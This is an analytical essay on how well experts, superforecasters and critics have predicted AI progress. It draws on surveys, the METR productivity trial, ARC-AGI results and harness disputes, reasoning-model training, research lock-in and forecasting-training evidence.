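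The panel was asked to forecast METR's time horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected over eight months.

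LEAP asked its panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to estimate AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started out more doubtful and moved about twice as far, so as a group they were not dogmatic, though they may still have moved too little. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer.

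In another LEAP question, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" one in 2030 as the best description of events. As the blogger titotal explained, the institute misreported the answers as probabilities when it said that the average expert gave "rapid" a 23% chance. For example, a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

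The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed way of deciding whether it happened. It added that its main findings also rested on other evidence. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. People who expected less progress therefore had no suitable option, and the description may have raised their idea of what was normal. The 23% is therefore a poor measure of what experts believe, but the criticism doesn't affect the questions about benchmark scores.

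The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more researchers, but mostly about events too far off for their forecasts to be scored yet. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Its December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. A major problem here meant something like one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize.

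In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution and may need several years to do it. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

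### How the optimists did

The most detailed optimistic forecast scored so far is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they had described. At that pace, a change they expected within two years would take about three. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate to about 75% based on further data.

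That average covers large errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%, and they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Forecasters have therefore sometimes overestimated benchmark progress, even in a period when they mostly underestimated it.

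Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published them individually. Their overall grade depends on how they combined the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, and the median gives 84%. They also had to decide how to treat an error in one of their graphs. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace on the published graph but 104% of the pace their model implied.

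Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. He included his own forecasts, which had been more optimistic than most. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The outcome fell within the range he had given for three of his five formal forecasts, and AI progressed much faster than he had predicted in the other two.

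Todd gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which involves distrust of AI. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate. He often forecast something in between, but it stayed fast. He also expected that after rising from 2% to 4%, scores would later rise from 10% to only 12%, when at that stage they were more likely to double again, to 20%.

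Todd is less critical of company leaders, who he thinks were only a little too optimistic. By his account, someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18 would have done well. But that range allows the leaders to be wrong by a factor of three, which would turn a five-year forecast into one of up to 15 years. Todd also worked out the rule after seeing the results, from 18 unusually fast months. Elon Musk's 2019 promise about self-driving Teslas was not met even within the extra time the rule allows.

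Todd's evidence is stronger for benchmarks and revenue than for wider effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### A trial in which experts expected too much

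The clearest case of AI experts overestimating the technology comes from a METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who maintained large, well-established software projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Describing the tasks first mattered because AI can otherwise make people look productive by leading them to write more code or take on different work.

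The researchers measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them according to their accuracy.

| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | −39% | 37 minutes |
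| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. Yet they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects left AI little to add, and that the projects were too large and complex for it to handle well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

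The trial is good evidence that experts can be overconfident about a new method and that users' impressions are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the result applies to skilled people working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025. The experts' 88 errors also count as only one surprise, since all the experts were predicting the same quantity.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero. The estimates also probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% admitted holding back tasks for the same reason. Lower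 pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse.

Later evidence suggests larger gains, but it is less rigorous. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed that AI made their work three times as fast and, depending on the wording, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that AI made seven of its staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it, but treated this as a loose upper limit on their overall gain. People tend to use AI where it helps most, so these figures exaggerate the time saved across all their work.

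Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree. METR's November 2026 investigation, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), put the company's pace of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The experts who expected a speed-up in 2025 were wrong about the developers they were asked about, but may have been only about a year early about programmers in general.

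### Benchmarks and real work

Sceptics who underestimated benchmark scores could still be right about how useful AI is. Naam made the most detailed case for this in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into METR's time horizons implied tasks of roughly six hours at Google (41 times as long) and nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long). By his estimates, the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

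Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. If the company figures reflect specialists' times, only a three- or fourfold gap remains. Naam accepts that specialists are faster but thinks this falls well short of explaining the whole gap. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

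The size of the gap also matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, it would reach the current benchmark estimate in about 20 months. Naam argues this won't happen, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But his evidence is a few months of data from one company. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the models became more useful.

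Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives another reason to expect such gaps. When it was written, the best systems completed just over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, yet they could find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. No single time horizon describes what AI can do, so benchmark trends are unreliable guides to work that differs from the benchmark. Naam's figures come from AI research and may be equally unreliable for other jobs.

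The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of visible disruption more puzzling. Todd's scoring supports the distinction, since forecasters missed the rise in benchmark scores but were right about employment and output. Rapid revenue growth complicates the distinction, because it suggests that buyers find AI useful. But AI could be worth $100 billion a year to its buyers and still be too small to notice in world economic output.

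### What a fair test needs

A run of low forecasts can mostly reflect one mistake, in which case it is not proof of dogmatism. If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur. But the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four. If the outcomes had been as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but competent forecasters would occasionally make one like it.

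More questions of the same kind would not help much. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions tell us about as much about a group's average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, four questions are worth 1.3 independent ones, and forty are worth only 1.4. The forecasts of 2022 and those of 2025 are more useful together, because different surprises affected them, but the 18 months that Todd studied may amount to little more than one observation of a trend that stayed fast.

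The choice of questions can also affect whether forecasters look biased. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no bias in either direction. Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI progress, since many of the supercomputers were used for other work. In a fair test, researchers would choose which measures matter before anyone sees the results. They would also include some methods likely to fail, so that the test could detect excessive enthusiasm as well as excessive doubt.

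The scoring must not discourage honest answers. Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, which forced some people to sound more certain than they were. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that their payments did not always reward experts for stating their true beliefs, though this is unlikely to explain why so many expected a large benefit.

Even a perfect set of questions would measure accuracy, not dogmatism, which concerns how people respond to evidence. Tetlock tested this by asking some of his experts in advance how probable an event was if their own view was correct, and how probable it was if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should revise their confidence in their view. Experts whose predictions had failed revised it by less than the calculated amount, and the hedgehogs revised it least.

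The same test would work for AI. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance to the view that language models will soon do most programming. She says that a certain benchmark result has a 50% chance if that view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio of 5 should raise her estimate from 20% to about 56%. If she raises it only to 25%, she has made about a seventh of that change. An enthusiast who barely lowers his estimate when the result fails to appear would also be updating too little. Nobody seems to have tested AI researchers this way.

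The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he has not, it will be only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, which is almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.

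## Researcher surveys and the dispute over large language models

Both sides of the dispute over large language models can claim to be outsiders. Supporters recall how long experts dismissed neural networks. Critics reply that language models now attract most of the money and computing power, so anyone who doubts them is the dissenter. Surveys of researchers help show which view prevails and how well researchers know what their colleagues think.

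### What language researchers thought of each other

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues did. The gap between actual and guessed agreement was largest for the statement that existing techniques, given all the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

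| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model that learns only from text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

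Researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scale. People who felt "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who felt slightly confident.

The sample was small and not random. Michael and colleagues analysed responses from 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 73% were academics, 58% were in the United States, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter. These biases may partly cancel out, because academics were more critical of private firms than people in industry were, while Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think a text-only model could understand language.

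The wording matters more, because someone who expected scaling to solve all but one important problem would have had to disagree. The 83% who disagreed were therefore not all sceptics. In the same survey, 57% said that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

Such misjudgements could produce lock-in even if no researcher is dogmatic. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. If 82% of the field wants more work that draws on other sciences but each person thinks only half do, many may wait for someone else to start.

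### Later surveys

The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 senior researchers. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Most respondents (76%) said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

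Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% those in the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share for AGI was similar, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people, not 475. They may also have been unusually sympathetic to older methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

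Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the survey result as a verdict on large language models. This does not exaggerate the number of doubters, since anyone who thinks all current approaches together will fall short should think the same of any one of them. But "dead end" goes too far, because a method that is not enough by itself can still be an essential part of a later system, and the survey question did not cover that possibility.

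*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey than AAAI's, which invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 answers. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. This is compatible with AAAI's result, because a researcher can expect AGI to come eventually and still doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce it. If the two samples had represented the same population, at least 27% of it would have held both views, because the 51% and the 76% of AAAI's respondents who had that doubt add up to 127%.

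Neither survey contains much that can be scored as a forecast. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or specify a date, and "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% one. Their paper appeared in March 2026, but people responded in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. AAAI's study ended in spring 2025. The results therefore don't show how the systems of 2026 have changed researchers' minds, and surveys of AI timelines ask a different question.

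The answers help to identify the prevailing paradigm. Language models dominate the field's work, but most respondents in AAAI's sample doubted that these models will be enough for AGI. A forecaster therefore can't rule out that either side has become complacent from being in the majority.

### The Bitter Lesson

People who expect scaling to keep improving AI often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

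Sutton argued that a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper. The hand-built knowledge then stops helping and may get in the way, while search and learning keep improving. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* notes that he also thought researchers resist the lesson because building in their own knowledge gives them early success and personal satisfaction.

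This is a theory of lock-in, and the histories of speech recognition and ImageNet support it. But Sutton chose four successes as his examples. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which also relied on a general method and highly parallel machines, failed. The essay sets no limit on how long a method may take to succeed, so its supporters can always say that a stalled method needs more computing power.

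Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" does not settle whether language models are the kind of method that wins or the kind that loses. They use enormous computing power, but they learn from text in which people have already written down what they know. Sutton himself criticised them in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that they learn to imitate what people say, have no real goal by which to judge whether an answer was good, and do not keep learning from experience once in use. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson. Anyone who cites the essay in support of language models therefore has to explain why human text counts as data and not as built-in human knowledge.

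### What three critics predicted

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet are probably the best-known critics of relying on language models. Each has a theory about what the models lack and has made predictions that are easier to check than the theory.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which can apply a rule to any case it covers.

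LeCun has an argument about errors as well as the one about data described earlier. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.005% of the time. The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on the word "irretrievably", which assumes that the model can't go back and correct its errors. If it corrects 99% of them, a 10,000-token answer would be right about 90% of the time.

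Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar task may show only that the system has had a lot of practice. He devised a set of puzzles, later called ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing and has to work out the rule. He also co-founded ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles and their successors. ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that one of its own expectations failed, and this is listed at the end of the table.

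| Who and when | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong by 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024, with GPT-5 absent or disappointing and no reliable cure for false answers | Largely right, though OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model that December |
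| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks, such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, by the end of 2027 | Undecided |
| Chollet, December 2024 | The next set of puzzles might hold o3 below 30% | Right, since the released version scored about 3% |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Undecided |
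| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI will need more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games | Wrong |

Six predictions are too few to rank the critics, but the two that succeeded concerned only a particular model or a single year. LeCun's 2022 claim concerned every future model of a certain kind, and it failed almost at once. His example became famous and may have entered the training data, but later models also handle many variations on it.

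A failed example doesn't refute the theory behind it. LeCun still holds that learning from text alone will not produce human-level ability, and current models don't test that claim directly because they also learn from images and rewards. But a forecaster should give less weight to a theory whose examples keep turning out to be false, even if its author can explain each failure.

On this record, none of the three is a dogmatic sceptic. Marcus accepted a bet with named tasks, a deadline and judges. LeCun has conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. When o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles, he called it a "surprising and important" advance and said people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

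### ARC-AGI and the dispute over harnesses

Chollet's puzzles have become a continuing test of the critics' case, because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for about five years, until o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 at very high cost. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. ARC Prize reported that the best score in that year's contest, which limits computing power, was 24%, and that nobody won the grand prize. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 without those limits.

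ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at launch scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes back its moves and controls what earlier information it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories, using features that the model's developer built for it.

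OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official test harness understated the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under that harness, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The complaint is reasonable, since a person playing the game doesn't forget her thoughts after every move. ARC Prize reasonably answers that a shared interface allows fair comparisons and that a future AGI ought to manage with it.

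The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness accounts for the other 37 points. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the software vendor Strands Agents, reports that score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is the company's own result and a poor basis for comparing models.

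Even the lower score is a serious problem for anyone who expected language models to fail at unfamiliar tasks. The action counts are an even bigger problem for Chollet's theory, which is about efficiency. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. But it was much less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,400 attempts at that rate, far more than the number of games in the benchmark.

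ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life often lacks. Opponents of the sceptics may see this as moving the goalposts, but Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That test is vague, but evidence can count towards it. The first set of puzzles took about five years to solve, the second eleven months and the third about six months. Laboratories now devote more attention and money to the puzzles, which explains part of the acceleration, and "solved" meant a different score each time. Even so, someone who shares Chollet's definition should now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2024.

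Astra's methods also complicate Marcus's case. According to ARC Prize, Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented a compact notation for objects and plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote search programs and small software libraries for particular games. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbols, and in 2025 he claimed that models which run code had vindicated him. His opponents can answer that a neural network learned to produce Astra's notation without anyone designing it. ARC Prize's observation supports the claim that symbols are useful for reasoning, but counts against the claim that people must build the symbolic machinery into the network.

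### Are reasoning models a concession?

The hardest case to score is the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. In outline, the training works like this:

1. Engineers start with a language model that has learned to predict text.
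2. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

DeepSeek weighted each attempt by

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

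If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

People who believe in scaling see this as a continuation of the same approach. The network has the same basic design, it still gets most of its knowledge from text prediction, and reinforcement learning and giving it longer to work both use computing power to improve its answers. These two techniques are close to the two methods Sutton recommended, learning and search.

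A 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues supports them. Reasoning models beat the text predictors they came from on a single attempt, but the original models caught up or did better when both had very many attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Reinforcement learning therefore seemed mainly to make existing abilities reliable, rather than to create new ones. However, a wrong method will sometimes give the right answer by luck in hundreds of tries, and laboratories have since used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

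Critics regard the same models as a concession. They say companies promised for years that larger text predictors would be enough, and then added rewards, checkers and time to think. The critics' best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, on which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, scored about 5% in 2024. Months later o3 scored 75.7%, even on its cheaper setting. DeepSeek's results also support the critics' view. According to the company's first report, reinforcement learning alone raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Marcus adds that rewards work best where a program can check the answer, which is much easier in mathematics than in law or history.

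Longer thinking also has limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates reasoning systems from base language models and notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. Astra's results were less regular. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5% at low and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none". In this test, what the model could remember mattered more than how long it thought, although lowering the effort doesn't undo what it learned in training.

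The critics have the stronger case that predicting more text was not enough, since companies would otherwise have had little reason to add such different training. But a critic who said in 2022 that systems built on language models would soon stall was wrong, and the additions that kept them improving were not the ones Marcus had proposed. For a forecaster, predicting a stall was the worse mistake. Someone who wrongly expected progress to come from larger text predictors would still have forecast high scores, while someone who correctly saw their limits might have forecast low ones.

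The surveys contain the same ambiguity. Reinforcement learning was an established technique in 2022, so the systems of 2026 might count either as the "scaled-up implementations" that Michael and colleagues asked about or as something new. People should decide which before they see the results. Otherwise, they could count success as continuity and failure as proof that the models needed something else, and no result could test their claim.

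### Lock-in on the winning side

Even if language models succeeded on merit, researchers could become locked into them. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and graphics chips happen to do this very well because video games need similar arithmetic. A method that follows many branching chains of logic gains much less from these chips.

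Her argument complicates the Bitter Lesson. Computing became cheaper for methods that suited the chips, so the general methods that won did so partly because they had the right hardware. Their success then attracts investment in more chips, data and software of the same kind, which a rival method must compete against too.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure whether the field's interests had in fact become less varied. They used an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers, picked out those on AI and had a program sort their summaries into topics. They then applied three kinds of measure. One looks at how evenly papers are spread over topics and another at how different the topics are. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two:

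*D* = sum over all pairs of topics of (*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the topics' shares of the research and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is small if the topics often occur in the same papers. Suppose two similar neural-network topics are 0.2 apart and each is 0.9 from a symbolic topic. If their shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, *D* is 0.176. If symbolic research shrinks to 4% and the others grow to 48% each, *D* falls to 0.081. A measure based only on the distances would stay the same, because all three topics still exist.

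Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research stagnated in the years before 2020, while the number of papers grew very quickly. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a great deal of data and computing power. These findings do not show that AI research has collapsed into one idea, because a topic whose share of papers halves still gets five times as many papers if the field grows tenfold.

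Their data stop in August 2020, before ChatGPT's release. More recent figures show industry building a growing share of models. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Neither figure measures the variety of ideas, which could be wide among companies or narrow among universities. A speaker at a discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium pointed out that published papers may also understate the dominance of neural networks, because much industrial work is never published.

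The usual reply is that people should concentrate on a method while it keeps producing results. Scores on a test of unfamiliar games rose by 55 points from one OpenAI model to another, which is a very large gain. Asking talented researchers to leave such a method for one with no comparable results would slow progress now for an uncertain benefit later. A small share of researchers can also keep working on alternatives, as Kitcher's model allows, and LeCun has started a company to pursue one.

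This is a good reason for most researchers to work on language models. It is a weaker defence of the present balance, because a company that keeps working on an alternative does not receive all the benefit. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers neglect a second-best technology even though society would gain if some of them maintained it. The benefit may come only when the leading method stalls, and rivals can then use the neglected one too.

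High returns are also a poor guide to how long they will last. Symbolic AI produced useful expert systems until shortly before its market collapsed. The best-funded method has the best equipment, so its lead over a method tested on a few small machines may be weak evidence that it is better. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same modest amount of data and computing power, then increase it in steps to see which improves faster. If the less-funded method gains more from each step, it deserves more money even while its scores are lower.

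## Tested ways to update without dogmatism or credulity

Supporters and critics of language models have both been wrong too often for a forecaster to adopt either side's view wholesale, so she needs habits that improve her forecasts whichever side is right. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleagues tested several such habits in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date.

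### Training and teamwork

The project's researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability and others to none, and had some work alone and others in teams. The course taught people to look for comparable past cases, average multiple estimates, and watch for common biases. Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that training and teamwork each improved calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 30% of events happen, someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

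Because the assignment was random, these results are good evidence that training and teamwork caused the improvement. The evidence for elite teams is weaker. The best 2% of first-year forecasters did very well when they were put together in teams, but they were already the best, so it is hard to say how much the teams added.

Welton Chang and colleagues examined all four years in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016). The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, for example, trained ones would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but few other interventions this short have such good evidence behind them. The experiment tested the course as a whole, so it can't show which lesson helped. Forecasters who said they had used comparable past cases tended to score better, but this correlation may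 arise because careful people both look up past cases and forecast well for other reasons.

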